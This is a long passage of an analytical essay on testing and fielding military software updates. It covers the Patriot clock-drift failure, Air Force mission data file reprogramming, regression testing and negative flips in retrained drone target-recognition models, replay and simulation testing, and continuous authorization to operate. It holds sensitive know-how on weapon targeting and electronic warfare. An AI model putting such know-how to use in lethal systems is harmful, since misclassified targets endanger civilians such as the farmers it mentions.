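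Saǧlam also gets the order of events wrong. He says the programmers left out some of the calls while trying to fix the fault behind the Dhahran failure. The version of 16 February had not reached Alpha Battery when the Scud hit, so a mistake in it can't explain the failure. If a patch was responsible, it must have been an earlier one, already in use when the Israelis recorded the shift.

It is not certain that the clock error was the cause. The Seattle Times reported that Army investigators called a software fault the most likely explanation but concluded that nobody would ever know the exact reason. Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*, relayed an Aviation Week report that this Scud was flying faster than the software's limits allowed. Another early explanation was that it had begun to tumble. The clock error has better support, because Israeli recordings showed the window shifting on working batteries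 and this battery had been running for 100 hours, five times the limit. A fast or tumbling Scud might have been harder to track, but the battery would have lost an ordinary one too.

### Which regression test would have caught it

The Army tested its wartime patches. Saǧlam describes two updates, each changing several hundred lines of code, that went through simulation and a live firing. GAO's count of six modifications presumably includes smaller ones. The commander of the American Patriot crews in Israel said this testing took two weeks, when it would normally have taken two years. Two weeks is about the pace of the fastest documented drone updates in Ukraine.

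The new conversion routine would have passed if tested alone, because it was more accurate than the old one. The Patriot would probably also have passed a repeat of its earlier trials if the testers had started the system shortly before each trial, because the window moves by only seven metres in the first hour.

An endurance test, with the system left running for several days and fed a simulated Scud every few hours, would have found the fault. The Army ran an endurance test after the war. But a 100-hour run takes more than four days of a two-week cycle. A much quicker test is to set the clock to 100 hours (3,600,000 tenths of a second), play a recorded Scud track, then set the clock to zero and play the same track again. The predicted positions should agree to within a few metres, but with this fault they would have been more than half a kilometre apart. The tester doesn't need to know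 the right position, only that a missile's path doesn't depend on when somebody switched on the radar.

This works as a regression test only if Skeel is right about the patch. In that case, the version before the patch would pass and the version after it would fail. If the mismatch predates the patch, both versions would fail by the same amount, and a team that only compared versions would find no difference. So the test also needs a fixed limit, such as a maximum shift of 10% of the window after 100 hours.

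Simulating 100 hours of continuous operation would have taken few resources, but officials saw no reason to do it because they believed that crews switched their systems off after a few hours. Hefley (1992), in *Re: Patriot Missile Software Problem*, argued that the problem was understanding how soldiers used the system and giving them clear instructions, regardless of the programming language or hardware. The project office could have asked every battery how long its system had been running, and the answer from Dhahran would have shown that the eight-hour assumption was wrong.

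To check the partial fix, the programmers could also have listed every place where the software converted time and confirmed that each used the same routine. That would have been tedious in a program of over a million lines, but Skeel's account involves only about half a dozen such places. When several computers share a task, the check also has to cover every machine, as the trading firm Knight Capital discovered in 2012 after updating only some of its servers. Tests that score only how well the system tracks Scuds would favour a version that fires too readily, which is a danger for a system that shot down two allied jets in 2003.

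## Electronic warfare reprogramming and the F-35's mission data files

The Patriot's programmers had to change code during a war, but the US Air Force has spent decades on a way to respond to new enemy signals without changing code. Its combat aircraft carry a loadable mission data file, which the sensors and jammers use to match signals to threats and determine how to respond. When an enemy radar starts transmitting differently, engineers can often replace the file instead of modifying the program.

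The aircraft's receiver picks up a radar's pulses and measures features such as their frequency and spacing. The program looks for a matching entry in the file. If it finds one, it can show the pilot what kind of radar is transmitting, and it may start jamming. In the Mitchell Institute's podcast *Winning Tomorrow's Fight*, an Air Force commander explains that engineers adjust the file whenever aircraft bring back signals that don't fit it. On the F-35, the file also affects where the sensors search, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Engineers make a separate set of files for each region where the aircraft may fight.

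### From an unfamiliar signal to a new file

The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) sets out the rules for reprogramming for everyone from intelligence analysts to flying units. The process begins when intelligence agencies record foreign signals and analysts or software flag the ones that differ from the database. Aircrews can also start it by reporting that their equipment missed a radar. Analysts elsewhere check whether the enemy's radar has really changed, but the reprogramming centers start work without waiting for the answer.

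Engineers at a center then work out whether the new signal defeats the current file. They may recommend doing nothing, changing tactics, rewriting the file or the program, or buying new hardware. They send the affected units a message, like the one the Patriot crews needed in 1991, that describes the problem and suggests tactics to use until a fix arrives.

If a new file is needed, the engineers write it and test it in the laboratory. The manual allows them to test it on real equipment, by computer simulation or by "critical analysis", so an engineer's reasoning can apparently replace a trial. Flight testing happens only "if required". In an emergency, the center sends out the file before anyone has checked that it works with the ground equipment that loads it. A higher headquarters then authorizes the new file, and the unit's commander decides whether to load it.

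The Air Force treats changes to the aircraft's program more strictly than changes to its mission data. A change to mission data alone doesn't count as a modification of the aircraft, so it doesn't require a modification proposal. New versions of the program normally need a formal technical order, and engineers must always test them against the support equipment.

### From quarterly updates to a three-hour goal

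The manual's goal is for a center to release an emergency change within 24 hours, and an urgent one within 72 hours, after someone validates the need for it. In practice the work has taken much longer. In 2021, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues asked the people responsible for each step how long it took, as part of the research for *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2023), a RAND study for the Air Force.

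| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyze it | Real time to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Assemble the intelligence on the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the data file | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, for lack of intelligence |
| Test the update (F-16) | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Test the update (F-35) | No separate estimate | 6 months | 12 months |
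| Load it | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

The testing times don't separate data files from flight programs, so they probably overstate the time needed to test a small data change. But the experts said that even a non-routine file update for one known threat took weeks or months at best. That is no faster than the Russian volunteers who update drone radios every two weeks, although the Air Force's engineers work with far more complicated equipment.

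The Air Force created the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in 2021, partly to speed up reprogramming. The wing also develops jamming signals and assesses the Air Force's electronic warfare equipment (Breaking Defense, 2025). In September 2023 its commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, told reporters that the Air Force had been updating its F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers quarterly, which was too slow. For the most dangerous new threats, he wanted to send out an update within three hours of a pilot detecting them, according to Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). In that time a frontline unit would have to send its recordings to Florida, and the wing would have to analyze them, write files in the formats of different aircraft and send those back. Koslov called this a "moonshot" and said that no existing network could move the data fast enough.

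Nine months later, Koslov said the wing had nearly reached its goal, with more than half of its 70 systems at or below three hours (C4ISRNET, 2024). It is unclear what those three hours covered. In one of the wing's exercises, Rapid Raven 24-1, timing began when the wing received an emergency request for new files, according to Air Combat Command, so it excluded the time needed to notice the new radar and ask for help. If the claim rests on exercises like that one, it leaves out much of what Koslov had included in his goal. Recordings also normally become available only after the aircraft lands, so if a pilot meets a new radar two hours from base, the flight home takes up two of the three hours.

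No public statement since then shows that the wing has met the goal. Colonel Larry Fenner, who took over in July 2024, told DefenseScoop (2024) that he would not set a number, because people who reach a number think they have done enough. Later that year he declined to describe the current cycle to Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*). He was still looking for software to automate the search for unusual signals, which suggests that people were doing much of it by hand. *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026), published by DVIDS, the military's own news service, describes a general watching the wing verify mission data files in March 2026 but does not mention three hours or any other time. The wing may have dropped the goal, or it may have met the goal and kept quiet because an enemy would like to know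 how long a new radar mode will stay useful.

The best-documented recent F-35 file took much longer than three hours. In 2024, the Navy sent the carrier Abraham Lincoln to the Middle East earlier than planned, with a Marine F-35 squadron aboard. Engineers normally needed three months to produce a file for such a deployment. They produced this one in six weeks, according to Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025), and it arrived two weeks after the squadron did. The file contained more than 100 intelligence updates and design features, so it was a far bigger job than adding one radar. The engineers tested it in the laboratory, but whether they saved any of the time by testing less is not public.

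Updating a file quickly also doesn't help until the unit loads it. At a Red Flag air combat exercise, a unit of older fighters lost several aircraft, on paper, to a simulated threat that was missing from its files. Engineers at Eglin sent a new file before the next mission, but the unit didn't know it had the file and lost aircraft again. The following day it loaded the file and lost none to that threat. Koslov told this story to show that the files work. The new file may well have prevented further losses, but by then the pilots had also met the threat twice. Under the manual, units have 72 hours after loading a file to report it, which makes it hard to track which file each unit is using.

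### Agile Integrated Reprogramming and its risk matrix

If laboratory testing takes too long, a center could release the file earlier and tell the commander that it has had less testing. The wing has tried a version of this called Agile Integrated Reprogramming. Aronson reports in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* that the wing's 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron tested parts of the process at exercises from Black Flag 22-1 to Red Flag 23-1. The process centers on a Mission Data Risk Matrix, which the squadron uses to tell commanders how much risk comes with a file that has had a faster review.

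The Air Force does not appear to have published the matrix's risk levels or explained how the squadron assigns them. Risk matrices in engineering usually combine the severity of a failure with its likelihood. Engineers can often judge severity without testing. For example, mistaking one search radar for another is less serious than missing the radar that guides a missile. Likelihood is harder to judge because the skipped tests would have helped to establish how likely an undiscovered error is.

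An invented example shows why the commander still needs a number. Suppose an enemy radar has a new mode that the old file can't recognize, and aircraft will meet it on 20% of their missions. A new file recognizes it. But after a shortened test, the engineers think there is a 5% chance that the new file contains a mistake that hides a different radar, which aircraft meet on 60% of their missions. With the old file, pilots will face an unrecognized radar on 20% of missions. With the new one, the average is

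$$0.05 \times 0.60 = 3\%$$

So the commander should probably load the new file. If the chance of a mistake were 40% rather than 5%, the average would be 24% and the old file would be better, assuming that missing either radar is equally dangerous. The decision depends on whether the engineers can distinguish between those two chances, and with little testing they may not be able to.

The average also doesn't show how the failures would be distributed. Most likely the file is fine. But if it contains the mistake, every aircraft that loaded it will miss the radar on the same night. A commander with 40 aircraft might accept a 3% risk to each of them independently and still refuse a 5% chance that they all miss the radar together. A single rating of "low" or "medium" wouldn't distinguish these two risks.

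Finding out whether the matrix works would take many files. If it rated ten files at a 5% risk of serious error and none of them had one, the true risk could still be 15%, because at that risk ten files in a row would be free of serious errors about one time in five ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$). A few exercises can show whether commanders understand the ratings, but not whether the ratings are accurate.

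Still, the idea seems procedurally sound to me, because a commander choosing between two files should know which one has had less testing. The manual already requires a message explaining what will happen if a unit loads a new file and if it doesn't. A drone brigade could send the same kind of message with a new guidance release with almost no effort.

### What Pentagon testers found at the F-35 laboratory

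The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin makes and tests the F-35's mission data files for all the American services. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, its report for 2017, criticized the laboratory's cumbersome software tools and outdated hardware. The laboratory had begun work that summer on files for a new version of the aircraft's software, and DOT&E expected a fully verified set to take 12 to 15 months. The Pentagon had budgeted $45 million for upgrades in 2014 and 2015, but the F-35 program office never started the contracts.

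One of the worst shortages was in signal generators, which imitate enemy radars. In 2019 the laboratory increased the high-fidelity channels on each of its two test lines from three to eight, but the program office's own 2014 analysis had recommended 16 to 20. With too few channels, engineers can check that the aircraft recognizes a single radar, but they learn less about what happens when many radars transmit at once with their pulses mixed together, as they would in a modern air defence network. DOT&E also found that some of the equipment couldn't feed signals to the sensors in a way that matched open-air performance.

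Flight tests could have made up for some of this, but DOT&E wrote in its report on 2020 that the program office had recently reduced or eliminated funding for flight tests of new files. That left only laboratories that DOT&E considered inadequate. These findings are several years old, and the laboratories may have improved since.

The aircraft's software made the laboratory's work harder. The program office planned to release new software every six months, but one release took about 13 months and needed 12 test builds instead of four. The file-writing tools were specific to particular builds, so a new build could require new tools as well as new files. Mission data also usually took longer to finish than the six-month cycle allowed. As a result, the final combination of software and data received little or no testing before it reached squadrons, even if each had passed its own tests. Operational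 testers and frontline units found significant problems.

Program updates have remained slow. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reports DOT&E's finding that the F-35 received no new combat capability in 2025. These delays make it tempting to use the data file to work around problems that should be fixed in the program. Vedula and colleagues found that the Air Force sometimes does this, and that the workarounds eventually make the software inflexible and reduce its performance.

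### Changing data and changing behavior

Mission data files look like a good precedent for a drone force that wants to update its software every week. Engineers change the files repeatedly because the enemy has changed something, and in an emergency they may do so with little testing. How far the precedent applies to drones depends on what makes a small data change reasonably safe.

In a hypothetical library, the entry for a missile radar covers frequencies from 9.0 to 9.2 gigahertz, with 500 to 520 microseconds between pulses. The enemy moves the radar to 9.3 gigahertz, so an engineer extends the entry to 9.4. If the program compares each signal with the entries one by one, the new file can change the label only for signals between 9.2 and 9.4 gigahertz with that pulse spacing. The engineer can search the database for anything else that transmits such signals. If she finds a friendly ship's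 radar, she can narrow the entry or add another feature that separates the two. In a library of 2,000 entries, a computer can compare the changed entry with the other 1,999 in less than a second. The Air Force's databases include American and commercial signals as well as enemy ones, partly so that engineers can make this kind of check.

The check isn't complete. Because the F-35's file also guides the sensors' search, an instruction to spend more time listening around 9.3 gigahertz may leave less time for other frequencies, and the aircraft may then be slower to detect a radar whose entry hasn't changed. A data file can also crash the program that reads it, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did on millions of computers in 2024. But the engineers know that a new file can cause these problems and can test for them, because the program that reads the file has stayed the same.

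A retrained recognition model has no separate entries to compare, because it uses the same weights to score tanks, tractors and everything else. A developer who adds pictures of camouflaged trucks to the training set can't tell from the new weights which other scores have changed, so she has to run the model on pictures to find out.

This difference is easy to miss because model weights, like mission data, come in a file that can be loaded without changing any code. If a drone force copied the Air Force's rule that data-only changes are not modifications, and counted weights as data, a retrained model could be fielded without the review that a ten-line code change would get. Even a single setting, such as the lock-on threshold, can affect how the drone treats every camera image. A better rule would depend on whether engineers can say in advance which inputs the weapon will treat differently.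 They can mostly do this for the radar entry but not for the retrained model.

A wrong entry in an F-35's mission data file may give the pilot a false label or set off the wrong jamming. That can be fatal, but the pilot has other sensors and usually decides whether to fire. A drone with terminal guidance, however, may misclassify a tractor as a tank after losing its link, when nobody can overrule it.

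The organization behind the files would transfer much better to a drone force, because it doesn't depend on how the recognition software works. A drone force could keep a permanent laboratory with recordings of enemy jamming and pictures of targets, which Ukraine has begun to do with the Brave1 Dataroom. It could also give crews a standard way to report failures, sort the reports by urgency and send out interim tactics while programmers work on a fix.

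### When the aircraft learns in flight

The Air Force's method depends on having recorded a signal before. Older radars used a few stable signals, so engineers could describe them in a table and update it occasionally. Vedula and colleagues explain that software-defined radars can produce unrecorded signals and switch between them rapidly, and conclude that Air Force equipment needs to adapt within seconds to minutes. Even a file produced in three hours would describe signals that such a radar had stopped using.

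One response is to deliver files faster. Air Force Reserve Command's *F-16 receives in-flight software update during recent flight test* describes a test in which an F-16 received a new mission data file by satellite and loaded it while flying. The file came from a laboratory hundreds of miles away, so engineers could still test it and a commander could still refuse it.

Cognitive electronic warfare, which uses machine learning on the aircraft to recognize a new threat and work out a response during the mission, would remove that step. Koslov said in 2023 that a box that reprograms itself was "pretty far away". If one arrives, no one will test the new settings in a laboratory before the aircraft uses them, and there will be no file to rate with a risk matrix. Two aircraft that took off with identical software could also land with different settings because they had encountered different radars.

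Designers could limit the damage by letting the software choose only among jamming responses tested in advance, and by blocking frequencies that friendly forces use. Testers could also confirm that the blocks hold. But the order of the responses matters too, because an adaptive enemy radar may react differently to each sequence, and ten permitted responses allow 100,000 sequences of five. The laboratory would therefore need a simulated enemy that reacts, as well as recordings. After each aircraft landed, engineers could also download what it had learned and test it before other aircraft received it, but the first crew would already have relied on it in combat.

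## What regression tests catch when a target-recognition model is retrained

An engineer who edits one radar entry can list the signals that the edit affects. Software teams choose which regression tests to repeat in the same way. A large program may have thousands of tests, so a tool records which parts of the program each test uses. If a drone's software has 2,000 tests and a programmer edits the low-battery warning function, the tool might find 60 tests that run this function or use a value it produces. The programmer repeats those 60 and skips the other 1,940.

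Researchers call a selection method safe if it never skips a test that the edit could affect. According to *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026), such methods have a thirty-year history and work by analyzing the source code. They trace which instructions control whether others run and which use values that others produce. Even for ordinary code, this can miss timing effects, such as when the logging task delayed the steering commands.

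Selecting only the tests that use the changed part of a program doesn't work for a retrained recognition model. Every picture passes through the same weights, so the tool would select every test. According to the same paper, a map of the program's dependencies doesn't show the change in behavior.

The team can run every stored picture when it is testing only recognition. If the drone's computer processes 30 pictures a second, 10,000 pictures take less than six minutes. The team has to choose its tests more carefully when each one is a flight. *CASPER* (2026) describes a compromise for language models, in which testers run a few cases from each group on the changed model to estimate which groups it now handles worse. The team could do the same with its stored pictures, then use its flights to test the kinds of target with the most new errors.

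### Fifty new failures behind a better average

Suppose an old model classifies 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and a retrained one classifies 920 correctly. The average has improved from 90% to 92%. Comparing the models picture by picture gives this result:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
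| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 50 pictures that only the old model got right are called negative flips. Their number can't be calculated from the two models' average scores, because a net gain of 20 correct pictures could come with anywhere from 0 to 80 negative flips. Of the new model's 80 errors, these 50 are also ones that crews never saw the old model make.

The evidence that the new model is better is weaker than it looks. Exactly one of the two models is right on 120 pictures, the new model on 70 of them and the old model on 50. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 8% of the time.

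What the 50 pictures show also matters. If 40 of them show tractors that the new model labels as tanks, farmers are in more danger than before, even though the average is better. Somebody on the team should look at the pictures, which would take less than an hour.

The old and retrained models have to go through the same harness, the code that feeds tests to a model and scores its answers. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) found that revising the harness changed which tests passed even though the model's weights stayed the same. A team that updates its harness and its model in the same week should first run the old model through the new harness.

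### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

New errors can do disproportionate damage because people learn where a system fails and adapt to it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues hired online workers to play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin, which labelled objects as defective or not and was right 80% of the time. A worker who accepted the label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead get the correct answer from a perfect solver, but earned nothing for that object. Accepting every label would also earn nothing on average, since 80% of 4 cents equals 20% of 16 cents. To make money, a worker had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

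Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better when the improved version made no new errors. When it made new ones, they did worse than workers who had kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn Marvin's faults again.

Drone operators are in a similar position when they choose a target for the guidance software. The Khartiia commander who knew that his software mistook puddles for vehicles could avoid locking on near puddles. If retraining fixed that fault but made the model confuse haystacks with vehicles, he would keep avoiding puddles and lose a few drones before he learned to avoid haystacks. The workers also had 75 rounds to learn the new version and saw the result after each one. A crew that gets a new model every week and rarely sees why a drone missed may never learn one version's faults before the next arrives.

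Bansal and colleagues also measured how many of a classifier's correct answers stay correct after retraining. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times for each of several tasks. The worst result came from predicting which patients would die in hospital, where the second classifier was better overall but got right only 40% of the cases the first had got right. The other combinations of task and classifier kept between 53% and 76%. These figures are probably worse than a drone developer would see, because a classifier trained on 200 examples gets many of its right answers by luck.

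Retraining can introduce new errors even when the data stays the same. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, 2020) trained a simple credit-risk model twice on the same 6,000 records, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the records. Both versions were right about 70.5% of the time, but the second got 5.5% of the first one's correct cases wrong, and about 22% of its errors were new.

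They then added mislabelled data, as a team might when gathering thousands of new pictures in a hurry. In one experiment, they took a model that reads printed characters and retrained it on five times as much data, with a quarter of the labels swapped between easily confused pairs such as the letter "o" and the digit "0". Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit "0" fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital "Z" fell from 79% to 21% even though nobody had swapped its labels, so a team that checked only the characters with bad labels would have missed that drop.

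Checking accuracy class by class can also miss regressions. In an experiment with film reviews, Srivastava and colleagues corrupted the labels of comedy reviews only. At some levels of corruption, the new model improved on both positive and negative reviews but became worse on comedies. A drone's model could improve on tanks and on trucks while becoming worse on both in snow. A list of negative flips would show this even if nobody had thought to make snow a category.

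Image recognition has the same problem on a larger scale. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two large networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If the differences were evenly balanced, replacing one network with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images without improving accuracy. Starting from the old model's weights, as a hurried developer probably would, still left negative flips in their tests.

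### What it costs to prevent new errors

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips with a training method called focal distillation. It penalizes the new model when its outputs differ from the old model's, with a larger penalty on images the old model classified correctly. With a smaller network retrained on the same data, negative flips fell from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the total error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. When the new network was larger and more accurate, the method cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92% but lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points.

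Averaging the outputs of 16 networks did better still, with 1.70% negative flips and fewer errors overall. But the drone would need to run all 16 networks on every picture, which is a lot of computation for a cheap onboard computer.

Adding new classes is harder, and a drone force has to do it whenever the enemy fields a new vehicle. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, focal distillation reduced negative flips only from 8.05% to 7.07%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) explains that each new class reduces the margin between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the nearest rival, so a slight shift can change the label. Their method gives the new classes an artificial bonus during training, which forces the model to learn wider margins for the old ones. On a standard image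 collection, it cut negative flips from 9.15% to 6.09%, or about one image in 16, with almost no change in the total error rate. The method adds a training run to every update, because developers first have to train a separate model on all the classes, then use it and the old model to teach the final one.

Another approach is to keep the old model and consult it when the new one seems likely to have regressed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines possible warning signs of negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, in six updates of language models. No single sign worked best everywhere. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence distinguished a negative flip from another question 82% to 85% of the time when the comparison included only questions that the old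 model had answered correctly. On the full set, this fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. A drone in flight has no record of which answers are correct, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but also discarded correct new answers, and only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain. The results may differ for image classifiers, but the trade-off would be the same.

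None of these methods necessarily protects against an enemy who tries to fool the model. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that Yan's training method was not designed to preserve resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. A new model could classify every stored picture as well as the old one and still be easier to fool with camouflage. The stored set should therefore include pictures altered to deceive the model. Developers should also keep some pictures private and out of training, because a model tuned every week against the same test set will eventually do well on that set and less well elsewhere.

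### Why a replay cannot test interaction behavior

Stored pictures can show what a model recognizes, but not what happens after the drone acts on that recognition. To test that, testers can replay recorded encounters, run simulations in which the opponent responds, or fly the drone on a range. Most of the published research on the first two methods concerns self-driving cars.

In the simplest kind of replay, testers play a recorded video to the new software and note what it would have done. The video shows the old version's flight, whatever the new version decides. In a more realistic kind, the new software steers a simulated vehicle and the simulator generates what its camera would see, while everyone else follows their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025) tests driving software this way. The kind of replay can affect the results, since driving systems in *RealEngine* (2025) scored lower when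 the simulator carried out their steering than when they only planned from recorded scenes.

Replay is useful for regression testing because both versions meet exactly the same encounter and the test costs little to repeat. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its driving model among simulated vehicles that respond to it but tests it among recorded ones, so that faults in the simulated drivers can't affect the score.

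Replaying a recording can overstate the new version's performance because the recorded opponent doesn't react to anything that version does differently. Suppose a recording shows a truck driver who notices a drone at second 17 and brakes hard at second 20. The drone, running the old version, arrives at second 22 and misses. The new version recognizes trucks sooner, so in the replay the drone arrives at second 17, while the truck is still driving steadily, and hits it. In a live encounter, the driver would also have noticed the drone five seconds earlier and braked at second 15, and the drone might have missed again.

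The error can also go the other way. If the new version holds back for ten seconds, the recorded driver brakes for a drone that isn't there yet. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, because they all contain reactions to the old version.

A recorded encounter remains good evidence until the new version first does something the opponent could notice. Testers can find that point automatically by comparing the two versions' steering commands. If the commands never differ, the whole recording is good evidence. Replay is therefore good for confirming that an update changed nothing, but it becomes less useful the more an update changes.

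### Opponents that respond

In a responsive simulation, a program drives the truck and brakes when the simulated drone comes into view. This can test how the drone and the driver interact, if the program reacts as a real driver would. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) was built to check this for road traffic. It makes the tested car depart from the recorded drive and examines whether the simulated vehicles around it respond. An armed force would need a similar check for simulated truck drivers and jamming crews, but would have much less data for it because the enemy doesn't provide it.

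A simulator's images affect test results, as does the behavior it simulates. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same driving software through the same scenes and got different results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles. A drone may likewise fail in simulation because the simulated tank looks wrong.

Testers can reduce these problems by keeping the opponent and the graphics fixed when comparing two versions. But the new version may happen to exploit a weakness that only the simulated opponent has, so it is safer to use several opponents that behave differently. Drones in the same group also need joint testing, because separately trained agents can fail together even after each has passed its own tests.

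Flights on a range have real weather, real cameras and a driver in the truck who reacts to the new version, though he is a friendly soldier guessing what an enemy would do. The main limit is again the number of flights, since a series of 20 has about a 36% chance of missing a new fault that appears in 5% of encounters. The team may do better to use those flights to repeat the encounters in which the simulator shows the largest difference between versions. If the difference doesn't appear on the range, the simulator is wrong.

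### Carrying evidence to the next version

When a team edits ordinary code, it can keep old evidence by showing that the edit didn't affect the part tested. Researchers have looked for a similar way to keep evidence about neural networks, mostly in formal verification. A verifier is a program that proves a statement about every input in a defined set. For example, it might prove that a model will still label a certain picture a tank if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2%. Such proofs can take a lot of computing, so reusing them would help.

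*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that reuses work between questions about the same network. The verifier splits the problem into cases according to which of the network's units are active and records the combinations that can't occur. If the next question concerns a smaller set of pictures, such as brightness changes of up to 1% instead of 2%, those combinations are still impossible and the verifier can skip them. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. The reuse is valid only if the new question falls within the old one and the weights stay the same, so it doesn't carry over to a retrained model.

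Other tools reuse work between a network and a retrained version of it. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes one called FANC, which builds templates from its analysis of the first network's inner layers and adapts them to similar networks. This saves time, but FANC still has to verify the new network because the old proof isn't evidence about the new weights. These proofs also cover only small, exactly defined changes to a picture, and nobody can define the set of all pictures of a tank in mud.

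Ordinary test results can carry over in a weaker way, if the team measures how often the two models disagree. Whenever the new model is wrong about a picture, either the old model was wrong too or the models gave different answers. Therefore

$$\text{new error rate} \le \text{old error rate} + \text{disagreement rate}$$

Measuring how often the old and new models disagree requires no labels, so the team can run both on every frame of last week's flights. If extensive testing showed that the old model was wrong on 3% of pictures, and the two models disagree on 0.5% of the new frames, then the new model is wrong on at most about 3.5%.

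This works only for small changes. In the 1,000-picture example, the models disagree on at least 120 pictures, so the upper limit on the new model's error rate is at least 22%, although its actual error rate is 8%. Focal distillation helps here too. In the retraining experiment by Yan and colleagues, it cut the share of images that only one model got right from about 13% to about 4.5%. So a developer who uses it to reduce negative flips also keeps more of the old test evidence.

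The old error rate must still apply to the new frames, so the camera, image processing, lock-on threshold and class definitions must stay the same, and the targets must stay similar. If the enemy has started covering tanks with metal cages, both models may misclassify them as sheds, and the disagreement rate will be zero despite the errors.

A drone can fly differently under two versions of a model even if they disagree on very few frames. A drone that covers its last 500 metres at 40 metres per second sees about 375 frames at 30 frames a second. If the versions disagree on 0.5% of frames, and the disagreements are spread evenly, each approach will include about two. Guidance software that averages over many frames may be unaffected, but if it acts on a single frame, the drone may turn toward a different object. The people and weapons around it will then respond to a flight that isn't in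 the old tests or the recordings.

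## Continuous authorization of military software in the United States

After testing a retrained model, a developer of American military software still needs permissions to field it, including an authorization to operate, in which an official formally accepts the cybersecurity risk of running the system. Many defense agencies call this the longest step in developing and deploying software, according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

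The Pentagon has tried to shorten the authorization process with continuous authorization, which lets developers release updates without a new authorization each time, while their development process stays monitored. This could save a drone force months. But the official who grants it judges whether somebody could break into the system, so other people, working under other rules, still have to judge whether the drone will attack the right target.

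The Trump administration has rebranded the Department of Defense (DoD) as the Department of War (DoW), so the newest rules carry the second name.

### Why an authorization takes months or years

The department's traditional process is the Risk Management Framework. A team first rates how much harm a breach of its system could do. It then selects security controls to match, such as encryption and access logs, and builds them in. Assessors check the controls, and the team writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses they find. Finally, an authorizing official reads the documents and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

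A first authorization takes 6 to 36 months and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system, according to ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025). Federal officials and technology companies wrote the playbook, and some of the companies may gain from making the old process look slow. But the Pentagon has also blamed "static checklists and manual processes" for slowing the delivery of secure software, in a statement quoted by Breaking Defense.

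The documents also describe the system as it was when the assessors examined it. A team that releases every two weeks would ship 13 versions in six months, so the official could be accepting the risk of a version that crews had stopped using long before.

### Approving the team and its tools

The Air Force granted the first continuous authorization in April 2018, according to *History*, an account by the software company Rise8. It went to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that could produce a complete, current set of authorization documents for every release.

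DoD's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a department-wide memo, set three conditions for continuous authorization. A team must continuously monitor its security controls and show the results on a dashboard that the authorizing official can see. It must be able to counter an attack in near real time, and scanning for weaknesses and patching them is not enough to meet this condition. It must also build its software with an approved pipeline, the chain of automated tools that turns a programmer's change into a tested release.

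Under an ordinary authorization, the official considers one system as it stands, whereas under a continuous one she has approved the pipeline and its built-in limits. If version 4.3 of a drone's software stays within those limits, it is released without her signature. If a scan finds a serious known weakness in one of its components, the pipeline blocks the release.

The *DevSecOps Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* (Smiley, 2024) turned the memo's conditions into practices for the platform, the process and the team. In DevSecOps, development, security and operations staff work together throughout instead of handing the software from one office to the next. The guide also introduced specific security and development metrics, according to the security company Anchore (2024).

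DoD's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, a companion document, lists what a team has to submit:

- For the platform, the team supplies a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in a release. It also demonstrates each control gate, a check that a release must pass before it moves on.
- For the process, the team explains what opens and closes each gate and how it responds to an alert. A qualified outside party must try to break into both the development and the operational environments within 90 days, and then once a year.
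- For the people, the team shows that everyone has training for their role and no more access than they need. They also have to rehearse security incidents together.

These requirements address intrusion, sabotage and insecure components. A team could meet all of them without showing how its drone behaves when two vehicles are close together.

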